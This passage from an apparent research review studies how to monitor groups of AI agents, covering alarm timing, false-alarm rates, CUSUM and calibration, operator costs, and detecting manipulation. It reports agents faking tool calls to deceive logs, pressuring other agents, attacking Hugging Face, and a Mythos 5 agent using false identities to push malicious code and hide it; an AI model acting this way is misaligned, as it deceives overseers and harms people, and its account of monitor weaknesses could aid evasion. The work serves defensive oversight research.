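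A written guide should help people label the key step in a run. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), which studies single web agents, defines this step as the first critical error that the agent never corrects and that is associated with the final failure. The researchers wrote this rule after reading runs by hand and discussing the ambiguous ones. A guide for groups would also have to state whether a proposal counts before another agent acts on it, and how to order steps that happen at the same time. Two people could then label each run independently. Where they disagree, a cautious study would count an alarm as early only if it comes before both of the steps they chose.

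### How much time an operator needs

Felicia and colleagues count an alarm as timely if it comes at the first violation or within three steps after it. They chose three steps because that is typically how long a person or an automatic switch takes to halt a run. Only 23% of the 847-rule monitor's alarms in harmful runs were timely, about the same as for alarms raised at random times.

For a group, a lead time of three steps may be far too short. If 50 agents each take a step every 20 seconds, the shared record grows by three steps in just over a second. Studies of groups therefore need to report lead times in minutes as well as steps, and compare them with how long a response takes.

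Suppose each step in the purchasing example takes 20 seconds, and the operator needs two minutes, or six steps, to read an alarm and stop the agents. If the alarm comes at step 6, the operator can stop the run at step 12, too late to prevent the proposal at step 8 but before the money leaves at step 15. If it comes at step 11, the operator can't stop the run until step 17, after the loss. The alarm would have to come by step 2 to prevent the proposal.

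Actual response times can be longer. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the cheating spread to every remaining problem in less than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff now have to check a severe alert. When a group can change this quickly, only an automatic pause is likely to happen in time, and a person can decide afterwards whether to resume. The same is true of the loops in single models, where a lead of 172 tokens is about three and a half seconds at 50 tokens a second.

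Waiting for confirmation also reduces lead time. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a monitor that, for attacks that build slowly, watches for about 1/*g* turns before raising an alarm. The value of *g* falls toward 0 as the two strongest patterns of influence among the agents become equally strong. The monitor confirms an attack one turn after the first sign at *g* = 0.5 and nine turns after it at *g* = 0.1. The wait helps exclude brief bursts of harmless activity, but it is longest when the patterns are most closely coupled, which the researchers regard as a sign of a spreading attack.

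### Lead from the onset or from the end of the run

Many studies avoid labelling the onset by measuring how much of the run is left when the alarm comes. The two kinds of lead time are related as follows:

lead time to the onset = lead time to the end − time from the onset to the end

An alarm at step 12 of a 20-step run has a lead time of eight steps, measured to the end of the run. If the harm begins at step 15, the alarm comes three steps before it, but if the harm begins at step 5, the alarm comes seven steps late.

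The difference can be large in real data. On Apertus, the typical loop began around token 820 of a 4,096-token response. A simple monitor that measured how confidently the model chose its next words typically raised its first alarm 536 tokens into the loop. About two thirds of the response remained, so this late detection would look like a very early warning if measured from the end of the run.

The time between a warning and the end of the run is still useful when the concern is wasted computing, since it shows how much an operator could save by stopping at the warning. *PrefixGuard* measures lead time this way, so its lead times do not show whether the agents had already gone wrong when the warning came.

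AUROC can measure early warning if the monitor is given only evidence from before the failure. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a paper on failures in language model training, gave monitors a short stretch of each training run that ended a set distance before the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.67 when that distance was 10% of the run. This method needs no alarm threshold, but it excludes failures that happen too early in the run for the stretch to fit, which removed 14 of the 100 failures at the longest distance.

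The studies of groups differ from PREWARN in what starts the clock or in how they treat alarms before the onset.

| Study | What it monitors | Reference point | Alarms before the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Negri and colleagues | Text from one model | First token of the loop | Count as warnings |
| Felicia and colleagues | One coding agent | First violating step | Earn no credit |
| *PrefixGuard* | One agent | End of the run | Treated like any other alarm |
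| *AgentForesight* | Small teams | Decisive error | Count as mistakes in training |
| Luo and colleagues | Simulated teams | First visible violation | Ignored if they precede the planted risk |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Teams under attack | Turn when the attack enters | No attack to warn of yet |
| Mohsin and Rahman | Simulated committees | Round when the instruction arrives | No collusion to warn of yet |

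No published study of a group of agents appears to do these three things together: label when naturally occurring failures began, credit alarms raised before that point, and fix the false-alarm rate in advance. The data for a first attempt may already exist. In *AgentForesight*, the runs that failed without interference have a labelled decisive step, and the same collection includes harmless runs that could be used to set an alarm threshold. People would have to check the labels, because a language model assigned them.

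Such a study might find that some systems allow little time for early warning. If the decisive error is in the plan that a manager agent writes at step 1 or 2, as the early failures in Magentic-One suggest, a monitor has almost nothing to read before the onset. The operator would then have to forecast the failure before the run or detect the bad plan before the other agents carry it out.

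## False alarms and what they cost

A timely alarm helps only if people believe it. Someone has to decide whether to let the run continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June 2026. That decision should depend on how likely the alarm is to be correct. When harm is rare, that likelihood can be a few percent, even for a monitor that did well in tests.

### Rare harm and low precision

Suppose a company runs its agents 10,000 times and 10 of the runs are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the figures that Mohsin and Rahman reached with the best version of their probe trained on free choices. On average, the monitor will flag 4.5 of the harmful runs and about 100 of the harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. For a base rate of *b*, the formula is:

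precision = *b* × recall / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate)

The alarm is still strong evidence. A harmful run is 45 times as likely as a harmless one to set it off, so an alarm raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23. The chance stays low because harmful runs are rare.

If the company could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% without losing recall, precision would rise to 31%. But recall usually falls as the threshold rises, and in Mohsin and Rahman's test it dropped from 45% to 24% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

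| Monitor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% recall, 1% false alarms | 4.5 | 100 | 4% | 5.5 |
| 45% recall, 0.1% false alarms (assumed) | 4.5 | 10 | 31% | 5.5 |
| 24% recall, 0.1% false alarms (measured) | 2.4 | 10 | 19% | 7.6 |

Even the measured false-alarm rate of 0.1% is uncertain, because it comes from four false alarms in 3,894 harmless runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.26%. The probe trained with refusers had 70% recall at the measured rate, but it mostly detects whether an agent received an instruction to collude.

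Computer security researchers met the same problem decades ago. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considered a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are correct.

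Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. Doubling recall improves the odds that an alarm is correct as much as halving the false-alarm rate does. But recall can't exceed 100%, so a monitor that starts at 45% can only slightly more than double it, while its false-alarm rate could in principle fall a hundredfold.

He also expected people to stop responding to alarms. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system long before half of its alarms are false, though nobody had tested this in computer security. Intruders can exploit this by attacking when the guards are used to false alarms.

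### Checking again at every step

The 1% in the example applies to whole runs. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at every step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 50 steps is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The company would then get about 3,900 false alarms in its 10,000 runs. To get back to 1% per run, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per step. If it also scored 20 agents separately at each step, a run would contain 1,000 checks, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would set off an alarm in almost every harmless run.

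Checks within a run are seldom independent. If an unusual but harmless task raises every score in a run, the false alarms cluster in a few runs and the rate per run is closer to 1%. The operator can set the threshold from the highest score in each harmless run, as Mohsin and Rahman do, without having to guess how dependent the checks are. The resulting false alarm rate is valid only for runs of similar length.

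Some agents watch a market or a server for months and never finish. For these, the operator can measure false alarms by the average time until one occurs, which statisticians call the average run length. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures it for a single model by running a detector over one long stream of text without errors, resetting it after every alarm, and dividing the number of tokens by the number of alarms. The paper compares detectors' reaction times only after setting them all to the same average run length, because otherwise a detector could look faster just by raising more alarms.

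### Adding up weak evidence

Acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, and ignoring them makes the monitor useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a way out of this dilemma. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which Page introduced in 1954, offers another way to avoid reacting to every single signal. It keeps a running total of the evidence:

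*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log[probability of the score if harmful / probability of the score if harmless])

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold *h*. A suspicious step raises the total, and an ordinary step usually lowers it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long harmless period can't push it low enough to hide a later change.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless steps and on 1 for harmful ones. The logarithm is then the score minus 0.5. Scores of 1.6, 0.9 and 1.4 raise the total from 0 to 1.1, then 1.5, then 2.4. About 5% of harmless steps score above 1.6, so none of these scores is remarkable alone, but together they begin to look suspicious.

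The choice of *h* sets the trade between false alarms and delay. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to stop a model's reasoning once its answer has settled, gives the two relationships:

average steps to a false alarm ≥ e^*h*

average delay ≈ *h* / *D*

Here *D*, which is 0.5 in the example, is the average amount one harmful step adds to the total. The table compares CUSUM with a monitor that evaluates each score separately.

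| Average steps to a false alarm | CUSUM threshold *h* | Delay with CUSUM | Delay with single scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 9 steps | 11 steps |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 steps | 55 steps |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 18 steps | 305 steps |

When false alarms are made ten times as rare, CUSUM takes about five more steps to detect a change, while the other monitor takes at least five times as long. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's 1971 criterion, which means that no test with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay.

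A delay of 14 steps is longer than an average run in *AgentForesight*, so CUSUM suits agents that run for a long time, or signals stronger than the one in the example. If harmful steps scored two standard deviations higher instead of one, each would add four times as much evidence, and the delay would be three or four steps. Gains in practice can be modest. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, adding up evidence made the alarm 3.4 tokens faster, and the full detector took about 12 tokens.

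The proof assumes that the steps are independent and that the operator knows both distributions. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites earlier work showing that when the model of the change is wrong, the detection delay can exceed the time to a false alarm. If harmful steps in the example scored only 0.3 higher than harmless ones, each would lower the total by 0.2 on average, and the total would keep falling back to zero. If harmful steps scored lower than harmless ones, for instance because the agents work smoothly toward a bad goal, the monitor would raise alarms less often in harmful runs than in harmless ones.

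*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies CUSUM to networks of agents and automatically adjusts the threshold to hold the long-run rate of false alarms at a chosen level. Such a threshold has to rise when alarms become frequent, so an operator could see a steady number of alarms while misbehaviour slowly increased.

### Calibration on harmless runs

An operator who doesn't know these distributions can still set a threshold from the highest scores of harmless runs, as De Negri and colleagues do. Mohsin and Rahman's version also guarantees the false-alarm rate for new runs, provided they resemble the old ones. With *m* harmless runs sorted from the lowest peak score to the highest, and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at this position, rounded up:

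(1 − α) × (*m* + 1)

With 999 harmless runs ranked from lowest to highest score and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm threshold is the 990th score. A new harmless run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%, however the scores are distributed. Statisticians call this method conformal calibration.

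The method needs at least 99 harmless runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 999 for a rate of 0.1%. The guaranteed rate is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the true rate for any one threshold can be higher or lower. With 999 runs and a guaranteed rate of 1%, it will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%.

The guarantee fails when the new runs differ from those in the calibration set. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested the probe on a wording that was not in its training data. Honest agents with a private briefing then scored higher than expected, and false alarms exceeded the guaranteed rate. To restore the guarantee, they set the threshold using runs with a wording that was also absent from the training data. The false-alarm rate was then 1.0% for a guaranteed 1% and 5.6% for a guaranteed 5%, with a recall of 86%.

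This repair works because the calibration runs are unfamiliar to the probe in the same way as the new runs. The repair doesn't cover every kind of change. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee task and the code-review task, it still ranked runs very well (AUROC 0.994 in one direction and 0.966 in the other), but a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% and 4.0%. At 4%, the company in the example would get 400 false alarms instead of 100. It could reset the threshold using only harmless runs of the new task.

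The operator needs to know that the runs used for calibration are harmless. Suppose it calibrates on 10,000 unchecked runs, 10 of which are harmful, and sets the threshold so that 10 runs exceed it. If the monitor is good, those 10 will include many of the harmful runs, and the threshold will be too high to catch others like them. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring runs before the operator uses them for calibration. Agents that know about a monitor can also lower its recall.

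### When a weak alarm justifies action

A precision of 4% sounds useless, but whether it is depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a run with an alarm is harmful, *C* the cost of stopping a harmless run, and *H* the harm that a stop would prevent. Stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average and continuing costs *p* × *H*, so the operator should stop the run if:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

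In the purchasing example, suppose the company loses $40,000 from an unapproved payment and $500 from each needless stop. It should then stop any run with more than a 1.2% chance of being harmful. Acting on all 104 alarms would cost about $50,000 in needless stops and prevent $180,000 in losses on average. If a needless stop cost $5,000 instead, the chance of harm would have to exceed 11% to justify stopping a run, and stopping at every alarm would lose money.

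The rule should hold for the weakest alarm, because precision can average 4% even when many alarms barely cross the threshold and are almost never correct. If 1 in 1,000 runs is harmful and a stop costs $500, the threshold should be the score that a harmful run is 12.5 times as likely to produce as a harmless one. *H* counts only the harm that the stop can still prevent, so it is zero when the alarm comes after the payment.

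An operator can also do something less drastic than stop the run. The table compares five responses by their average cost per run, which includes needless interruptions and any harm that the response fails to prevent. The costs and effects are invented.

| Response | Cost if the run is harmless | Share of harm prevented | Average cost at *p* = 0.1% | At *p* = 4.3% | At *p* = 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
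| Continue | $0 | 0% | $40 | $1,720 | $12,400 |
| Slow the run down | $1 | 10% | $37 | $1,549 | $11,161 |
| Have a second model review it | $2 | 50% | **$22** | $862 | $6,201 |
| Ask a person | $20 | 80% | $28 | **$363** | $2,494 |
| Stop the run | $500 | 95% | $502 | $565 | **$965** |

With these figures, a second model should check every run, even without an alarm. An alarm with a precision of 4.3% justifies asking a person, but a full stop is cheapest only for the stronger alarm. One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, each with its own response. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system based partly on this idea. Its CUSUM alarms can trigger a model that judges the run, and the agent returns to a saved checkpoint instead of stopping.

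Even a mild response can do damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a monitor that predicted whether single agents would fail at a task. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning message. If *p* is now the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, the change in its success rate is:

change = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

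Here *r* is the share of failures that the response turns into successes, and *d* is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The response helps only if *p* exceeds *d* / (*r* + *d*).

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94, but its interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success on a set of research questions from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7 lost at most four percentage points. On simulated household tasks, which agents mostly failed even without intervention, the best intervention raised a third model's success by 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points, because the agents handled corrections badly. The failures in their study caused no harm, so an operator who fears a break-in might accept such losses, but should still measure them before assuming that a warning message does no harm.

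### What operators have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for their coding tools, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. These figures cover only single actions, and no operator appears to have published a false-alarm rate for monitoring whole groups of agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A model first made a quick yes-or-no decision on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and blocked 8.5% of them. It then reconsidered the blocked actions, reasoning before it decided, which lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

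With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 checked actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Anthropic limits the disruption by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way. The system stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

OpenAI's figures are for auto-review, the feature it also tried on runs from the Hugging Face incident. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. The agents carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox without review. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, all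 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4% of real actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
| OpenAI, auto-review | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overeager agents |
| Independent test of Anthropic's system | 19.8% | 81% |

The last row comes second-hand from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a stress test of 253 actions. The test varied how risky and far-reaching the actions were, and Claude Opus judged all of them, with human verification. The test probably doesn't represent ordinary work, but it suggests that an operator with unusual tasks should not rely on the published rates.

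OpenAI's 0.9% figure depends on counting all user-approved requests as harmless, but users approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

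This supports Axelsson's expectation that people stop paying attention. In the cost table, if a person prevented 13.6% of the harm instead of 80%, the average cost of asking at *p* = 4.3% would rise from $363 to about $1,500, well above the cost of a second model. But Anthropic ran the study to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. They also saw routine requests rather than alarms, and a person who gets one alarm a week might look much more carefully.

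### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose the purchasing company stops its agents at step 6, when the purchasing agent writes that waiting for approval would mean missing the delivery date. No one can then find out whether the agents would have split the order or asked the manager. An operator that stops every run with an alarm can count its alarms but cannot calculate their precision. If it retrains the monitor only on runs that finished, the retraining adds no data on the runs the monitor scores as most dangerous.

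Replaying old records, as OpenAI did after the July attack, avoids the problem, because those runs finished and their outcomes are known. But a replay doesn't show how the agents would have reacted to an intervention.

Another option is to restart a stopped run repeatedly from the step of the alarm, in a copy of its environment. If the agents split the order in 3 of 20 continuations, the probability of harm at that point was roughly 15%. The copy has to include the other agents and services, which is difficult if they belong to someone else. Agents may also behave differently if they notice that the environment is a copy.

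In shadow running, the monitor scores live runs but nobody acts on its alarms. The operator then sees every outcome and can fill in the whole table of correct and false alarms, but prevents none of the harm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would have to let 10,000 runs go ahead to observe 10 harmful ones. Shadow running therefore suits a trial with invented money or tightly limited permissions. It also depends on recognising harm afterwards, since a correct alarm is counted as false if nobody notices the harm.

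Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, each attempted with and without intervention. This shows whether intervening helps on average, but chance affects the result. An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time even without intervention, so some failures counted as damage from the monitor would have happened anyway. A second set of runs without intervention would show how often this happens. The pilot on household tasks also had few successes. The published percentages fit 16 successes in 150 runs, and 9 of those 16 became failures, so the true share of disrupted successes could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

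Comparisons of live runs under different kinds of oversight are weaker evidence if users choose the oversight themselves. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. People who approve actions manually may do riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

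Random release solves this by leaving the choice to chance. The operator lets a fixed share of low-stakes alarms pass, say one in five, and watches what happens. The share of released runs that turn out harmful is a fair estimate of precision for alarms of that kind. With 104 alarms, the company would release about 21 runs, with a 40% chance that none would be harmful. To measure a precision near 4% to within two percentage points, it would have to release about 400 runs. Even then, it would have little evidence about the precision of high-stakes alarms, which the operator can't responsibly release.

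According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a user can approve one refused action for a single retry, which the reviewer checks again. Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often users override a refusal. Frequent overrides would suggest that the reviewer is too strict, but users choose which refusals to challenge, so these are not a random sample, and users may be wrong about them.

Blocking only the irreversible step tells the operator more about whether the alarm was right than stopping the agents completely. The purchasing company could let its agents continue after the alarm at step 6 but require a person to confirm every payment. If the agents then submitted ten orders of $4,000, the company would know that the alarm was right and would still have its money. This works only when the harm has to pass through a step that the operator controls. In the July attack, OpenAI had no such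 step to block because the agents had found routes to the internet that it did not know about.

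## Anticipating manipulation of a kind not seen before

An operator can set an alarm threshold using only harmless runs, but needs examples of harm to measure how much of it the monitor catches. No examples exist for a kind of manipulation that nobody has seen. Manipulation means changing what an agent or a person believes or does through deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses rather than by giving good reasons. In 2026, agents pressed other agents to sacrifice their own tasks, and one tried to deceive a software developer, although nobody had told them to do either.

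### Who the target is, and when a warning is early

Agents can manipulate other agents, the people who check or approve their work, or the public. For each target, "before it manifests" can mean any of three moments.

| Target | Before the attempt | Before the target changes its mind | Before the target acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent | An agent starts looking for volunteers for a risky experiment | It urges a reluctant agent to take part | The reluctant agent has agreed but not started |
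| A person who approves work | An agent researches the reviewer | Invented colleagues praise the agent's code | The reviewer is convinced but has not approved the code |
| The public | An operator creates accounts that join online communities | The accounts repeat the same claim | People believe the claim but have not yet voted or donated |

A warning in the last column is often early enough, because the code does no damage until somebody approves it. When one agent manipulates another, the target may read a message and act on it within the same step, which leaves a monitor almost no time. When the target is the public, there is no single deadline for a warning, since some people will have changed their minds before others see the first post.

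### Pressure among the Hugging Face agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also ran experiments on themselves. For example, they tested whether an easier copy would replace an agent's target program if the agent took the original offline. An agent that tried this would probably fail its own task. According to METR, a coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to volunteer.

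An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent replied with a "strong GO", the board's term for permission to proceed, and argued that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise. METR did not confirm that KAM1196A ran the experiment.

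The claim that KAM1196A had nothing to lose was false. The agents believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had seen the flag by a forbidden route, as KAM1196A had. OpenAI ran no such check, so KAM1196A could have passed by submitting the flag. The sender was probably mistaken rather than lying when it used this argument to apply pressure.

Other agents faced similar demands. One with a very large budget left objected that it would forfeit its chance, but gave in after others told it to sacrifice itself immediately. Another received a GO on condition that it accept "permadeath", the permanent loss of its run. One agent also created time pressure by announcing a risky plan and allowing about 40 seconds for a veto. It went ahead when nobody answered.

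These episodes show that agents can push one another into decisions that damage their own tasks, but they don't show how often pushing works or how often it is needed. METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system identified an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an assignment or division of labour in 25. METR did not check the labels in detail, but they suggest that most of these agents had their own reasons to join.

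### False identities on GitHub

In the same month, agents tried to manipulate people during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

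Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in about 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, then created several false identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

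Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people or forbidden it from doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The incident shows that agents can deceive people without being asked to, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

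AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The team stopped every run within an hour. The unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, so the team detected them after they started rather than predicting them. It did so through general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the agents.

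### Persuading people, one at a time and in crowds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how far AI can move people's opinions. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants held text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

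| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | Additional shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

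The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

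An AI that persuades people with true facts has given them good reasons rather than manipulated them. But inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied, so their suspicion would be nearly useless for detecting false claims.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of collective manipulation, in which groups of agents infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. It is a policy paper in *Science* that argues for countermeasures and does not report an experiment. Its mechanism has some support from Ashery and colleagues' naming game, in which a committed minority of agents could switch the whole group to another convention. However, the game tested language models, not people, and the two papers share an author,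 Baronchelli.

### Matching known patterns

The simplest defence is to use fixed rules, a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions to look for known forms of manipulation. This can catch some new incidents, because many reuse old tricks. For example, people invented supporters for their own work long before AI agents did, so a rule against agents opening accounts in false names might have stopped the GitHub attempt early, even though AISI had never seen an agent target real people in this way.

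The approach fails when the trick is new. In July, OpenAI's agents learned to fake tool calls, so that the record of a run showed one command while the computer carried out another. METR's first search for deception, which used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, missed this. METR found the first examples in follow-up work and then wrote a search specifically for tampering. That search found successful fakes in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though it still missed some. The two searches aren't directly comparable because METR's data had grown between them, but the later one clearly benefited from a description of what to look for.

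It is also easy to describe the wrong pattern. A monitor that looks for emphatic language could miss persuasion by AI systems, which used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Looking for messages tailored to the target's personality may also be unreliable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether tailoring helps: one study found it made messages significantly more persuasive, and another found only small effects.

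A language model used as a monitor can also accept the manipulator's version of events. One of OpenAI's agents submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under the label "isolated diagnostics". METR's AI analyst did not make clear in its summary that the episode was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

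### Flagging departures from normal behaviour

A monitor that learns what ordinary runs look like can detect manipulation without a description of it. AISI's Tor alert worked this way, but it responded to the agent's use of Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, rather than to its messages to the maintainer. If the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection, the alert might not have gone off.

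The approach depends on a representative record of harmless runs, and it fails when harmless behaviour is also new. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, of which 10 contain manipulation, 200 are harmless but involve an unfamiliar task or tool, and the rest are routine. Its monitor flags 9 of the 10 manipulative runs, half of the unfamiliar ones and 0.5% of the routine ones. That makes 158 alarms, of which about 6% are correct. Two thirds of the false alarms come from the unfamiliar runs, which make up 2% of the total.

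Groups of agents often behave in ways not seen before. On 13 July, an agent on OpenAI's message board reported that it had confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. This would have looked like identity fraud to a monitor. The agents responded by signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents. The signatures protected against manipulation, but among a company's agents they could easily look like a secret code.

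What counts as normal can also change during an attack. At the peak, more than 90% of the board's active agents were working against Hugging Face, so a monitor that kept updating its baseline from recent activity would have classified the attack as normal.

The Max Planck Society's article for the public, *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, recommends looking for statistically unlikely consensus. Suppose 100 accounts each have a 30% chance of supporting a claim. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 50 support it is about 1 in 45,000. But real people read the same news and follow their friends. If the accounts form ten groups of ten whose members always agree with each other, that chance rises to 15%. A platform therefore has to know how strongly genuine users influence one another before it can call an agreement suspicious.

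### Measuring what changes in the target

An operator can check whether the target's beliefs or goals are changing instead of studying the manipulator's messages. This can work even when the technique is new, as long as the operator can recognize its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show that measuring such a change in people takes a rating before the conversation, another afterwards, and a control group.

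It also takes many people. Suppose someone's rating typically moves by 20 points between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the AI. A 13-point shift in one person could then easily have nothing to do with the AI. If 100 people talk to the AI and 100 do not, the difference between the group averages is accurate to within about 6 points, which is precise enough to detect a 13-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.9 points, like the one that remained months later, the researchers would need about 1,740 people in each group.

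Agents are easier to measure because an operator can copy them. To test the message that told KAM1196A to honour its promise, OpenAI could have restarted the agent from a saved state 20 times with the message and 20 times without it. If 15 copies went ahead with the experiment with the message and only 6 did without it, the message very probably caused the difference. OpenAI would have had to pause the real agent while it ran this test. An agent's written reasoning can also show a change of mind, as KAM1196A's did, but METR reads transcripts after the event and can only report what the agent wrote.

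A shift in belief does not by itself show manipulation, because good arguments and legitimate instructions also change minds, so someone still has to judge how the change came about. The larger problem with unknown forms of manipulation is that researchers need to know which belief to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for ratings of the policy that the persuader was arguing for. A manipulator that spent an hour making a reviewer feel tired or indebted would leave such a rating unchanged. An operator can ask agents broader questions at regular intervals, such as what their task is and which requests they would refuse, and compare the answers with those of a copy that has received no messages.

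### Provoking new forms in simulation

An operator can also try to get agents to invent forms of manipulation in a setting where they do no harm, then train monitors on the results. AISI's hacking exercise did this by accident. It was meant to compare two simulated networks, but its open internet connection made it a test of what agents do to strangers.

A safer version would replace GitHub with a copy in which language models or paid volunteers play the maintainers. Such a test needs tasks that agents cannot easily solve by permitted means, since both AISI and METR link impossible tasks to rule-breaking. It also needs many runs, because the GitHub sequence came mainly from one of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. If its true rate was 1 in 43, another 43 runs would have a 64% chance of producing it again, and the operator would need nearly 130 runs for a 95% chance. These figures are rough because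 they rest on a single case.

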